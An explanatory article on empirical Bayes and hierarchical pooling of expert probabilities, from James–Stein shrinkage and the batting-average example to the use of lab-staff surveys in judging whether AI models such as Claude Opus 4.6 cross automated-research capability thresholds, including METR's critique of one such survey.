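# Empirical Bayes pooling of expert judgements, and its use on AI capability and risk estimates from lab staff

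## What empirical Bayes does and what it needs

Empirical Bayes is a family of statistical methods for estimating many similar quantities together. In ordinary Bayesian statistics, the analyst writes down a probability distribution for an unknown quantity and then revises it using data. In empirical Bayes, the analyst estimates that initial distribution from the data, which requires data on several quantities of the same kind. Statisticians apply the method to gene-expression studies with thousands of parallel cases and to data sets with a few dozen.

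The quantities can be opinions. If each member of a panel of experts gives a probability for the same event, an analyst can treat each answer as a noisy measurement of that person's settled view and fit one distribution to the whole panel. AI developers now ask their own staff for such judgements because their models have roughly reached the limits of the benchmark tests that once ruled out dangerous abilities. Anthropic reported reaching those limits with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), by the outside evaluation group METR, found that Anthropic's conclusion about that model rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

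### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Suppose an analyst wants to estimate an unknown quantity μ from an observation z. The analyst needs a prior, which is a probability distribution for μ before seeing z, and a likelihood, which is the probability of observing z for each possible value of μ. Under Bayes' rule, the analyst multiplies the two and rescales the product so that it sums to one. The result is the posterior, the probability distribution for μ after seeing z.

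For a claim that is either true or false, Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds. The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, as Bradley Efron's textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* explains. A claim with a probability of 10% has odds of 1 to 9. Evidence that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false raises the odds to 3 to 9, a probability of 25%.

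Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition. The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p/(1−p)), so 50% becomes 0, 10% becomes −2.20, 1% becomes −4.60 and 90% becomes +2.20. In the example, the evidence adds ln 3, or 1.10, to −2.20, giving −1.10, which converts back to the same 25%. Log-odds also suit the pooling of probabilities because they run from minus infinity to plus infinity, as a normal distribution does, while probabilities stop at 0 and 1. The choice of scale changes the answer, as the plain average of 1% and 10% is 5.5%, but averaging their log-odds and converting back gives 3.2%. An answer of exactly 0 or 100% has infinite log-odds, so the analyst has to deal with it before averaging.

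### Where the prior comes from

Bayes' rule doesn't specify which prior to use, and different priors give different posteriors. *An Empirical Bayes Approach to Statistics* (Robbins, 1956) addresses this difficulty for problems that recur. It assumes that each time the problem comes up, a new true value is drawn from the same unknown prior, independently of the earlier ones, and that each observation depends only on its own true value. The analyst never sees the true values, but as observations accumulate, their frequencies approach the marginal distribution, which is the distribution of an observation averaged over the possible true values. Because the marginal distribution depends on the prior, these frequencies contain information about the prior.

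For counts that follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare independent events, Robbins did not have to estimate the prior. Whatever the prior is, the Bayes estimate for a unit with count x is (x + 1) times the marginal probability of x + 1, divided by the marginal probability of x. If 200 of an insurer's drivers had one accident last year and 30 had two, the estimated rate for a driver who had one is 2 × 30/200, or 0.3 accidents a year. The estimate from that driver's record alone would be 1.

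An insurer with thousands of customers can rely on raw frequencies like these. With a few dozen units they are too ragged, and the usual remedy is to assume a shape for the prior and estimate only its parameters. The simplest version has two levels, both normal:

μᵢ ~ N(M, A)

zᵢ | μᵢ ~ N(μᵢ, σ²)

The index i runs over the units from 1 to N, and "~ N(a, b)" means "follows a normal distribution with mean a and variance b". Unit i has true value μᵢ and observation zᵢ, and σ² is the variance of the noise in one observation. The true values all come from a prior with mean M and variance A. The parameters of a prior, here M and A, are called hyperparameters. For a panel of experts, with everything in log-odds, σ² would be the within-expert variance (how much one person's answer would vary if asked the same question again) and A the between-expert variance (how much the settled opinions of different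 people differ).

Averaging out μᵢ gives the marginal distribution,

zᵢ ~ N(M, A + σ²),

so the observations scatter more widely than the true values do, by exactly the noise variance. The probability of all the observed data under this marginal distribution, as a function of M and A, is the marginal likelihood. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior for each unit:

μᵢ | zᵢ ~ N(M + B(zᵢ − M), Bσ²), where B = A/(A + σ²).

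Shrinkage means that the posterior mean keeps only a fraction B of the distance between the observation and the group mean M. When the noise variance equals the variance of the true values, B is one half and every estimate moves halfway towards M. When the noise variance is much larger, B is near zero and each observation has little effect on its own estimate.

All of this assumes that M and A are known. Empirical Bayes estimates them from z₁ to z_N and then treats the estimates as exact, whereas full hierarchical Bayes gives M and A a prior of their own. The most common version of empirical Bayes replaces M with the average z̄ and estimates B as 1 − (N − 3)σ²/S, where S is the sum of squared deviations Σ(zᵢ − z̄)².

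Charles Stein reached almost the same formula without any prior. *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean* (Stein, 1956) considers several unknown means with one normal observation of each. The usual estimate of each mean is its own observation. Stein proved that with three or more means, some other rule has a smaller expected total squared error whatever the true means are. *Estimation with Quadratic Loss* (James and Stein, 1961) gave an explicit rule, which multiplies all the observations by a common factor estimated from their sum of squares. If the analyst shrinks the observations towards their average instead of a point chosen in advance, the theorem requires at least four means.

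The guarantee covers the total error but not the error for each unit. In a simulation in Efron's chapter, nine of the ten true means lay between about −0.8 and 1.9, and the tenth was 4. Shrinkage cut the total squared error from 10.12 to 8.13 and reduced the error for each of the other nine, but it nearly doubled the error for the mean of 4, from 1.08 to 2.04.

### Eighteen batting averages

Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, tried the rule on baseball batting averages. A batting average is the share of a player's attempts, or "at-bats", that end in a hit. They took 18 major-league players who had each batted 45 times early in the 1970 season and predicted each player's average over the rest of it, typically several hundred more at-bats. That later average stands in for the true value, so anyone can check the estimates.

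The version in Efron's chapter works directly on the batting averages. The 18 players' mean is 0.265. If each at-bat is an independent trial, the noise variance is 0.265 × 0.735/45, or 0.0043. The sum of squared deviations from the mean, S, is 0.0824. B is therefore 1 − 15 × 0.0043/0.0824, or about 0.21, so each player's estimate keeps roughly a fifth of his distance from the mean. Roberto Clemente hit .400, and his estimate is 0.265 + 0.21 × 0.135, or .294.

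| Player | First 45 at-bats | Shrunken estimate | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | .400 | .294 | .346 |
| F. Robinson | .378 | .289 | .298 |
| Santo | .244 | .261 | .269 |
| Munson | .178 | .247 | .316 |
| Alvis | .156 | .242 | .200 |

Across all 18 players, the shrunken estimates have 0.28 times the squared error of the raw averages. Efron and Morris got much the same result on a transformed scale that keeps the noise variance constant. Their total squared error was 5.01 for the shrunken estimates and 17.56 for the raw averages, and the shrunken estimate was closer for 15 of the 18 players.

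Shrinkage barely improved the estimate for Clemente, whose raw average was .054 too high and whose shrunken average was .052 too low. Efron and Morris deliberately included him because he was already famous as an exceptional hitter, and they wanted an extreme value that would be difficult for the method. They also discuss a compromise that caps how far shrinkage can move any estimate. With a cap of one standard deviation of the noise, Clemente's prediction becomes .334, and the group loses only about a tenth of the benefit of shrinkage.

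### What has to hold

Empirical Bayes needs many parallel units, a known noise level in each, exchangeability among them, and independence given the hyperparameters. The baseball example nearly meets all four conditions, which is partly why its results look so good.

The number of units matters because the analyst has only N observations for estimating M and A. Not knowing A increases total squared error only modestly. With ten units, a known centre and a prior variance equal to the noise variance, the James–Stein rule's expected error is just 20% higher than it would be if A were known exactly. Not knowing A distorts the stated uncertainty more, because the plain formula Bσ² ignores the error in B. Efron's chapter gives a correction that makes the interval about 60% longer for a player as far from the mean as Clemente.

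Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *An Old Look at Empirical Bayes*, raise a harder objection, from the Bayesian statistician Dennis Lindley. An analyst who uses the data to choose a prior, and then updates that prior on the same data, has used the data twice, and the answer depends on how the hyperparameters are estimated. With the batting averages, for example, choosing A to maximise the marginal likelihood gives a B of about 0.05, while the James–Stein formula gives 0.21 from the same 18 numbers and the same noise variance. They accept empirical Bayes as an approximation to the full hierarchical calculation, and a good one when many groups each contribute some information. But they warn that the intervals can be badly wrong when there is a lot of noise within each group and there are few groups, and 18 players already seems few.

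The noise variance can't be estimated from the scatter of the observations alone. The marginal distribution contains only the sum A + σ², so any split of the observed variance between true differences and noise fits equally well. In the baseball example, the noise variance can be calculated because each average is based on 45 at-bats. If each were based on 90, the same 18 averages would imply a B of about 0.61 instead of 0.21, and the estimates would shrink much less. In a 1982 lecture to the American Statistical Association, Carl Morris treated the noise variances as known so that he could concentrate on the main issues, but he added that in practice the statistician would usually have to estimate them, perhaps from repeated measurements within each group. A single probability from a single expert comes with neither repeated measurements nor a sample size.

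Units are exchangeable if relabelling them would not change the joint probability of their values. This means that, before seeing the data, the analyst has no reason to expect unit 3 to be higher than unit 7, or units 3 and 7 to resemble each other more than any other pair. This judgement depends on what the analyst knows, so a new fact can make it unreasonable. Someone who knew nothing of baseball could treat the 18 players as exchangeable, but a fan who knew Clemente's record could not, and would have been right to object to pulling his estimate towards those of lesser hitters. Efron's chapter sums up the general problem of learning from others in the question "Which others?" If the relevant difference is something the analyst can record, such as age, the analyst can shrink each estimate towards a value predicted from it. If the units fall into known groups, it may still be reasonable to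 make the weaker assumption of partial exchangeability, which holds within groups but not across them.

Bruno de Finetti showed why exchangeability leads to a prior. He proved that if an unlimited sequence of quantities is exchangeable, its probabilities are the same as if somebody had picked one distribution at random and then drawn every quantity independently from it. A finite set has the same structure if it could be part of such a sequence. Wu, Weinstein and Blei (2025), in *Bayesian Empirical Bayes*, use the theorem to state precisely what an empirical Bayes analyst does, which is to replace the full Bayesian's average over all the distributions that might have been picked with a single fitted distribution.

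Exchangeable quantities need not be independent. Tosses of a coin with an unknown bias are exchangeable, yet heads on one toss makes heads on the next more likely, because it suggests a bias towards heads. Once the bias is known, the tosses are independent. In the two-level model, M corresponds to the bias. If M is uncertain with variance V, any two true values have covariance V, but given M, their covariance is zero. This kind of correlation does no harm, and it is why the analyst can learn something about Clemente's average from Munson's.

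Correlation is damaging when it remains after M and A are given. Wu and colleagues write the probability of the data as a product with one factor per unit, each depending only on that unit's true value, and Robbins made the same assumption. Suppose instead that every observation contains the same extra amount c, so that zᵢ = μᵢ + c + eᵢ, where eᵢ is the unit's own noise. In baseball, c might come from a livelier ball in April. The observations are still exchangeable, since c affects all of them alike. Their deviations from the average are unchanged, so S is unchanged and c cannot be detected from the scatter. But the fitted prior centres on M + c, and shrinkage cannot remove c, because the shrunken estimates have the same average as the raw ones. If the livelier ball had added .030 to every early average, the predictions would have been .030 too high on average.

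The 18 players averaged .265 both in their first 45 at-bats and over the rest of the season, which Efron's chapter calls a coincidence. The best-known demonstration of shrinkage therefore had almost no shared error, meaning error common to all units. No one could have learned this from the early averages without the rest of the season's results to compare them with.

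## Choosing the repeated unit: experts, questions or AI models

In the baseball example, the repeated unit was the player, so the fitted prior described how much players differ in ability. In a survey of expert probabilities, the repeated unit could be the expert, the question or the AI model being rated. The formulas look similar in each case, but the hyperparameters describe different things.

| Design | Model, in log-odds | Data needed | Output |
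|---|---|---|---|
| One question, many experts | zᵢ = M + dᵢ + eᵢ | An answer from each expert, and an outside estimate of the within-expert variance | The distribution of opinion in the panel |
| Many questions, many experts | zᵢₖ = Tₖ + cₖ + uᵢₖ | Answers to many questions, with known outcomes for a good share of them | The panel's usual error, and how much that error varies |
| Many AI models, one panel | zⱼ = μⱼ + eⱼ | Ratings of many comparable models, and the noise in each rating | A shrunken estimate for each model |

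The subscript i indexes the experts, k the questions and j the AI models. T is the true answer to a question, c is an error that the whole panel shares, and d, e and u are deviations specific to single answers or ratings.

### One question put to many experts

Anthropic's survey of 16 employees about Claude Opus 4.6 came close to this design, since it concerned a single model. With a panel, the useful result is the fitted prior itself, because few people need a better estimate of what any one employee thinks. In the baseball example, by contrast, Efron and Morris wanted a better estimate for each player.

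What that prior describes depends on how the answers relate to the truth. An event that can happen only once has no frequency, so its "true" probability needs a definition. Satopää, Jensen and colleagues (2014), in *Probability aggregation in time-series*, use the probability given all the information available at the time. If T is that probability in log-odds, each expert's answer is

zᵢ = T + c + dᵢ + eᵢ.

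Here c is the shared error, dᵢ has the between-expert variance A, and eᵢ has the within-expert variance σ². Given T and c, the answers are independent draws from

zᵢ ~ N(T + c, A + σ²).

The truth T and the shared error c appear only as a sum. If T were one unit higher and c one unit lower, every possible set of answers would have the same probability, so the analyst cannot use the answers to tell the two cases apart. A larger panel gives a better estimate of the sum, which is the M of the two-level model, but splitting M into T and c requires information from outside the answers.

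The fitted prior N(M, A) is therefore a distribution of experts' opinions. It predicts the settled view of one more colleague from the same pool, and it would match a distribution for the true value only by coincidence.

Suppose five colleagues each put a 10% chance on their company's new model having crossed a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the company's safety policy requires further action. All five log-odds are −2.20, so the estimated spread is zero and the fitted prior puts all its probability on 10%. The colleagues may be right, but they would also give these answers if a fully informed person would say 40% (−0.41 in log-odds) and they all shared an error of −1.79. Colleagues who have read and discussed the same test results could easily share an error like that. Rounding may add to the agreement, because people whose settled views are 8% and 12% may both answer 10%.

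Some survey procedures are designed to produce agreement. In the probabilistic Delphi method, experts give their answers and reasons, see everyone else's anonymously, and then answer again, usually for two or three rounds. Wilson, Farrow and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events*, note that organisers expect the answers to move closer together. The final answers look the same whether experts have learned from each other's reasons or only deferred to the majority. If they have learned something, T + c may move towards T, but if they have only deferred, A falls and c does not change.

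### Spread of opinion, standard error and uncertainty about the truth

The margin in a pooled estimate of "10%, plus or minus something" could be based on any of three variances. Suppose five experts answer 3%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%. The log-odds of their answers have a mean of −2.17, which converts to about 10%, and a standard deviation of 1.08.

The first variance describes how much people disagree. It is A + σ² for their answers, or A alone for their settled opinions. Dividing A + σ² by the number of experts, N, gives the squared standard error of the mean, which describes how far the panel's average might move if the analyst drew another panel from the same pool.

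The shared error, c, adds to the uncertainty about the truth, T. If c has mean zero and variance κ², and the analyst has no other information about T, the variance of T given the answers is κ² + (A + σ²)/N. The survey provides no information about κ², so the table uses κ = 1.5 for illustration, which means a typical shared error multiplies or divides the odds by about 4.5. Each range extends one standard deviation either side of the mean.

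| | Variance | 5 experts | 500 experts, same spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers | A + σ² | 3.7% to 25% | 3.7% to 25% |
| Standard error of the mean | (A + σ²)/N | 6.6% to 16% | 9.8% to 10.7% |
| Uncertainty about the truth | κ² + (A + σ²)/N | 2.3% to 36% | 2.5% to 34% |

Recruiting 495 more experts makes the average very precise but barely changes the uncertainty about the truth. Clemen and Winkler (1985) similarly found, in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, that when sources depend on each other, the value of each additional one can quickly become very small.

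The spread of opinion can also overstate uncertainty. If κ were zero, 500 experts who disagreed widely would still locate T to within about a percentage point, because their individual errors would cancel. Since the spread can either overstate or understate uncertainty, anyone judging a published prior needs to know which of the three variances its interval reflects.

### A decision-maker who treats the answers as data

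In the supra-Bayesian approach, the missing information about c comes from a decision-maker, a person outside the panel who has a prior for T and treats the experts' answers as data. The decision-maker also needs a likelihood for those answers, and the posterior is the pooled result.

*The Consensus of Subjective Probability Distributions* (Winkler, 1968) describes a decision-maker who knows little, consults several experts and needs a single distribution for a Bayesian analysis. *Combining Expert Judgments* (Morris, 1977) derives a rule for a single expert judging a continuous quantity. If the expert is calibrated, the decision-maker should multiply the expert's distribution by their own prior and rescale the result.

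Applying that rule once for each expert can make a decision-maker far too confident. A decision-maker who starts from even odds and hears 10% from one calibrated expert arrives at odds of 1 to 9. If five experts say 10% and the decision-maker treats their answers as independent evidence, the odds become 1 to 9⁵, or about 1 in 59,000. *A Bayesian method for calibration and aggregation of expert judgement* (Hartley and French, 2020) reports that early Bayesian models, which treated experts as completely exchangeable and ignored calibration, often gave very narrow and overconfident posteriors. Winkler's later model, in *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* (1981), allows for dependence between experts, but its results are quite sensitive to how much dependence the decision-maker assumes.

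The shared-error model shows where this sensitivity comes from. Suppose the decision-maker's prior for T is N(m₀, τ²), the prior for c is N(0, κ²), and the five colleagues agree so closely that their individual errors don't matter. The posterior mean for T is then

m₀ + w(M − m₀), where w = τ²/(τ² + κ²).

The weight w has the same form as the shrinkage factor B of the two-level model, with the shared error as the noise. If a decision-maker starts at 50% with τ = 1.5, and κ is also 1.5, then w is one half and the result is centred on 25%, with a one-standard-deviation range of about 10% to 49%. If κ is 0, the decision-maker adopts the panel's 10% with no uncertainty. If κ is 3, the centre is 39%. The five answers are the same in each case, so the results differ only because of the decision-maker's opinion of the panel.

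The supra-Bayesian's value for κ is arbitrary, but so is the value in plain empirical Bayes, where anyone who reads the fitted prior as a distribution for T implicitly sets κ to zero. The supra-Bayesian has to write the value down, so a critic can dispute it.

This also makes clear whose probability the result is. Wilson and colleagues point out that an equally weighted average of expert distributions, the usual last step of a Delphi exercise, doesn't clearly represent anyone's belief. Hartley and French distinguish two uses. In one, a particular decision-maker is close enough to the work to supply a prior. In the other, the result should represent what a rational scientist would believe after hearing the experts, so the prior for T should carry as little information as possible. In the shared-error model, an uninformative prior pushes w towards one, so the centre returns to the panel's 10%.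 The variance is still κ², so a decision-maker with no views on the question still has to judge how far off the panel might be.

### Experts in groups

In Dennis Lindley's 1983 version of the approach, the decision-maker specifies a multivariate normal likelihood in which each expert can have an additive and a multiplicative bias, and each pair of experts has a correlation. Five experts require twenty of these parameters but give only five answers to a question.

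Albert, Donnet and colleagues (2012), in *Combining Expert Opinions in Prior Elicitation*, replaced the separate parameters with a hierarchy, which their 2010 draft of the same title sets out in detail. They sort the experts into groups with similar backgrounds or schools of thought. For log-odds answers, a simple normal version with groups numbered h is

zᵢₕ ~ N(μᵢₕ, σ²)

μᵢₕ ~ N(Mₕ, A)

Mₕ ~ N(M, G).

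The first two lines are the two-level model within a group, and the third adds differences between groups, with variance G. M has a weak prior. The hierarchy expresses partial exchangeability and prevents a large group from dominating a small one merely because it has more experts. In a simulation with ten experts in one group and two in another, a plain average of the experts' parameters barely reflected the smaller group, while the hierarchical result moved slightly towards it.

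The draft applies the model to two real panels. In the first, five French specialists, three from the Institut Pasteur and two from the agricultural research institute INRA, judged how likely mice were to die after being injected with the bacterium *Listeria monocytogenes*. Each chose a familiar dose, then gave quantiles for the proportion of mice that would die and probabilities for the number of deaths among ten mice. Albert and colleagues combined the answers in three ways. An equal mixture of the five distributions had two peaks, because two of the experts had quite different opinions. Averaging the experts' parameters removed the disagreement and gave a narrow curve with one peak. The hierarchical result was close to the narrow curve but wider, and it gave a higher probability to a mortality below 20% at the dose they examined.

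In the second panel, nine mathematicians and statisticians in three groups judged how long PhD students in applied mathematics at an Australian university take to submit a thesis. Each expert answered questions in two formats, presented in random order. One asked for the shortest and longest times for most students, and the other asked how many students out of a hundred would submit within, say, four years. The fully hierarchical method gave a distribution that peaked at 3 years, compared with about 3.5 for the simpler methods, and put about 17% of students beyond 4.5 years. The average times were similar across methods, all between 3.55 and 3.72 years.

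Asking each expert in two formats gives the analyst some information about within-expert variance that a single answer can't provide. It also allows a reply to Lindley's objection that empirical Bayes uses the data twice. For the mice, Albert and colleagues estimated the variances from the answers in one format, then used them in a Bayesian analysis of the answers in the other. They liken this to empirical Bayes without the double use of data. For the PhD panel, they also ran a full hierarchical Bayes analysis.

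Neither application checks the pooled distribution against actual outcomes. Albert and colleagues compare ways of combining the same opinions, but do not use the university's records of actual submission times. They write that the top of the hierarchy could be read as the true parameter, or "more realistically as the parameter representing the agreement of experts." If the analyst knows that a group leans one way, the model can include a correction, but the size of the correction has to come from other knowledge.

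The difficulty is worse for a panel drawn from a single company, because there is only one group. One group average contains no information about G, the variance between groups, and the difference Mₕ − M is then the same as the shared error c. Recruiting more colleagues doesn't help, since even with three groups, an unlimited number of experts in each would leave a variance of G/3 in the estimate of M.

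Wilson and colleagues extended the hierarchy to single probabilities for one-off events, which is what questions about capability thresholds usually ask for, and they suggest using the reasons experts give in a Delphi exercise to form the groups. They also tested the related method for continuous quantities on 45 past studies from a Delft University of Technology database. It scored better than individual experts, an equal-weight average and the "classical" method, which weights experts by their performance on seed questions (those whose answers the analyst knows or soon will). This is good evidence for the hierarchy as a way of combining opinions, though the test covered continuous quantities rather than single probabilities.

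### Many questions, some with known answers

*A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) observes that other models of this kind need either answers to several questions or a prior that the user supplies. Its own model instead uses people's predictions of how others will answer. The supra-Bayesian supplies a prior, while an analyst who has answers to several questions can try to estimate the shared error from them.

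When the question is the repeated unit, the panel has a separate shared error on each one:

zᵢₖ = Tₖ + cₖ + uᵢₖ, with cₖ ~ N(a, κ²).

The hyperparameter a is the panel's usual bias, and κ² is the variance the decision-maker had to guess. Outcomes help estimate both. A single yes or no shows little, but if events the panel rated at 10% keep happening 25% of the time, the panel's log-odds are about 1.1 too low in that range.

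Satopää and colleagues fitted a model of this family to forecasts by 2,365 people on 166 geopolitical questions that closed between 2011 and 2013. At least 212 people answered each question. Leaving aside changes over time, their model for a group of forecasters is

zᵢₖ = bTₖ + eᵢₖ,

where b is above 1 if the group's probabilities are too extreme and below 1 if they are too cautious. Even this many forecasts can't determine b on their own, because doubling b and halving every Tₖ gives the same predictions. An answer of 10% would mean 10% if b were 1, but 25% if b were 2. Satopää and colleagues therefore fixed b at 1 for one group, fitted everything else, and then chose the scale that gave the best score against the events themselves. They had to do this over several questions at once. On a single question the score could keep improving as the scale pushed the estimate towards certainty in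 the right direction.

Their correction is the same for every question. If the forecasters had all misread one country, the model would have no term for that mistake, so it would be included in the estimate of the truth. With nearly 800 people on an average question, the estimate would also look very precise. Outcomes on other questions can show how large such mistakes usually are, but not the direction of the panel's error on this one.

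Hartley and French thought Albert and colleagues had not shown how to adjust their hierarchical model for known miscalibration or how to choose its groups, so they added seed questions to do both. Experts who answer the seed questions similarly go into the same group, and each expert's answers set a factor that widens or narrows their stated range. The basic version takes three quantiles from each expert, which is too little information to correct the middle estimate as well. If the whole panel's estimates are too low, the ranges improve but their centre stays the same. Five quantiles are enough to correct the centre too.

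All of this assumes that the seed questions and the question of interest are exchangeable. An analyst who estimates κ² from staff forecasts of next month's benchmark scores, then applies it to a judgement about whether a model could run a research project alone, is assuming that staff make similar errors on both.

### Many AI models rated by one panel

The third design is the closest to the baseball example. The panel gives a probability for each of many AI models, such as the probability that the model can complete a certain kind of task unaided. The average log-odds zⱼ is a noisy measurement of model j's value μⱼ, and the prior describes how models differ. Disagreement between experts, which the prior described in the one-question design, is here noise in each model's rating, and more raters reduce it.

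Exchangeability is hard to defend when the models are successive releases from one company. Suppose a panel gives five successive models probabilities of 1%, 2%, 4%, 8% and 20%, and that B is one half. The mean of the log-odds converts to about 4%, and ordinary shrinkage moves the newest model's estimate halfway to that mean on the log-odds scale, from 20% to just under 10%. This pulls the estimate too far towards the mean, as happened with Clemente's batting average, but here the analyst could have predicted the error from the release dates. If the analyst instead fits a straight line through the five log-odds and shrinks halfway towards the line, the estimate for the newest model is about 19%.

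The units can instead be tasks. An analyst can choose thirty tasks of one type and ask the panel how likely a single model is to complete each one. Exchangeability is then easier to justify. Someone can also run the model on some of the tasks, which gives those questions known answers.

Without such checks, shrinkage leaves the shared error in place, as it would in baseball. If the panel understates every model's log-odds by 1, the error cancels when the analyst compares two models, so the panel can still rank the models correctly and measure the gaps between them. The error doesn't cancel when the analyst compares one model with a fixed capability threshold. A model that the panel puts at 20% should be at about 40%, and the analyst can't detect this from the other models' ratings, which have the same error.

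## Collecting probabilities from lab staff

Every design in the previous section starts with a probability from each panel member. Anthropic has published results from several surveys of its own staff, but these results are counts, ranges and medians. The surveys show what a developer asks in practice, and how much of the information a pooling model needs can be lost by the time the results are published.

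### Sixteen employees on Claude Opus 4.6

The February 2026 survey concerned a capability threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model crosses if it can do all the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document released with Claude Opus 4.6, gives the question. Staff judged whether the company had a more than 50% chance of being able to turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. They were to assume improvements in tooling and in scaffolding, the software that runs a model and connects it to other programs.

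Earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users, whose work may be unusually easy to automate. This time Anthropic included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance roles, though it acknowledged that people need a lot of experience with a model to judge it well. It didn't decide beforehand what result would show that a model hadn't passed the threshold, but it expected that if one had, many people from most or all parts of the company would answer yes.

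Eleven of the 16 said a replacement was unlikely within three months, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job. Several of the last five had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with this; some, for example, doubted that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either judged an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. It summarised the survey as 0 of 16. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a company-wide assessment of catastrophic risks, likewise stated that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

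The count of zero wrongly treated one missing answer as a no. Anthropic disclosed in correspondence with METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR proposed a more accurate summary, in which one person did not answer directly and the other fifteen put the chance below 50% after follow-up. METR expected Anthropic to correct the risk report and wrote a second version of its review on that assumption.

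Anthropic did not present the survey as conclusive, and called its case for ruling out the threshold more tenuous than for any earlier model. On a benchmark that asks a model to speed up a piece of code, Claude Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speedup with an experimental scaffold, more than double its result with the standard one. Anthropic took this as a sign that current tooling was limiting the model. The result also made it harder to predict the effect of three more months of tooling work, which the survey had asked staff to forecast.

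### METR's objections

METR graded its objections as minor, significant or critical, and made no critical ones. A significant objection raises meaningful doubt about a claim without overturning the main conclusion.

It rated the answer scale as a significant problem. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was one in a thousand had to choose the same answer as someone who thought it was 45%. If "likely" means at least 50% and "already possible" counts as 100%, the average of the 16 first answers could be anything from 22% to 66%. After the follow-up, the average of the 15 remaining answers could be anything from zero to just under 50%. Anthropic was using the survey to help show that a catastrophic risk was very low, but the answers could not have shown that even if everyone had chosen the lowest option. In log-odds, that option runs from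 minus infinity to 0, so anyone fitting a prior would have to assume where in that range the answers lie.

METR also doubted that staff are calibrated on such questions, and it considered this another significant issue. Better wording would not solve it. METR based its doubt on its own randomised trials of how AI affects developers' productivity. It was especially sceptical of views on a model's maximum capabilities from people who had not used the model much.

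METR raised three further objections that it graded as minor. One was about the survey's framing. The survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" (ASL-4 is a level of stricter safeguards), and it opened by telling staff that it was a main input to the decision about that level. The crucial question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought the wording might steer people towards answers that made the model look less capable, though it didn't think it inappropriate to mention the survey's purpose.

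The selective follow-up was another concern. METR pointed out that employees may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. It had seen only summaries of the conversations, and had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anybody hard.

This fault is more serious for a pooled estimate than METR's grade suggests, because it creates a bias even when nobody feels any pressure. Anyone who had misread the question as harder than it was would have been among the eleven who answered "unlikely", and Anthropic did not go back to them. Chance variation adds to the bias. If people's answers vary from one occasion to the next, the highest answers on any one day are disproportionately likely to be high by chance, so asking only those people again will usually lower the panel's average, whatever anyone says to them.

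The last minor objection was that there were too few responses. A larger panel would reduce the standard error of the average, but it would not correct problems with the scale or any error that the staff share.

METR also objected that, even if every survey answer were right, ruling out full automation would leave part of the danger unexamined. A model might greatly speed up AI development without completely replacing anyone, for example by doing all the engineering and running all the experiments while people chose the research direction.

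METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in the original risk report. METR's reasoning shows that a conclusion can be right even when the staff survey supporting it is weak evidence. One limit of the review is that Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, although Anthropic made no redactions.

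### Claude Mythos Preview and later models

Anthropic surveyed 18 people about its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, and reported the results in the model's *System Card* in April 2026. One participant thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four gave it a 50% chance of being able to do so after three months of work on scaffolding. Anthropic suspected these numbers would fall after a clarifying conversation, as happened in February, but it did not hold one.

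| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 16 | 18 |
| Already a replacement | 2 | 1 |
| Within three months | 3 said likely | 4 said 50% |
| Remaining participants | 11 below 50% | 13, with no answers published |
| Follow-up | Only the five higher answers | None |
| Headline result | 0 of 16 | The first answers |

The first answers hardly differ, at five of 16 and five of 18, although the headline results rise from zero to five. Anthropic's tests showed Claude Mythos Preview to be a far more capable model, so the flat result may mean that the extra capability did little for the skills that staff had found missing, such as managing an ambiguous task for a week. It may also come from different participants, a stricter reading of "replacement", or chance, which is a strong possibility with so few people. Nobody outside the company can determine from the published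 counts which explanation is right.

The threshold had changed too. Under the version of Anthropic's safety policy then in force, a model crosses it if it can replace the company's entire research staff at competitive cost, or if it dramatically accelerates AI progress, for example by doubling the pace. The survey still asked about an entry-level employee. A confident no is some evidence that the model can't replace the whole staff, but weaker evidence that it can't dramatically accelerate progress. A yes would not have established whether the model met either condition.

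Anthropic relied less on the survey this time. It based its conclusion that the model fell short mainly on its daily use of the model. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of applying the policy, made the judgement after drawing on conversations with employees and observations of their work. Anthropic considered the decision well informed but admitted that its basis was difficult to show to others. An analyst could treat the officer as a panel of one very well-informed member, but a single answer doesn't show how much people in the company disagree.

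Later documents contain less data that a pooling model could use. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 described internal measures that combine staff productivity estimates with data on usage and output. Anthropic kept most of these measures private for competitive reasons. It judged that AI assistance was "well short" of doubling its pace of progress on a sustained basis. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 described the assistance only as "short" of a doubling. Daily use was again the most important factor in the decision, and the discussion of automated research included no staff probabilities. In August, SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic still considered the doubling threshold unmet, but with less confidence than before. Anthropic was relying on its staff's judgement as the margin narrowed, but outsiders had fewer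 individual judgements to examine than in February.

### Polls about productivity

In March 2026 Anthropic also asked a much larger group, 130 employees from its research teams, how much more they produce with AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a median answer of about four times as much output with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI model, on projects they would have been doing anyway. The 16 participants in the February survey had answered a similar question with estimates from 30% to 700% more output, with a median of 100%, or twice as much.

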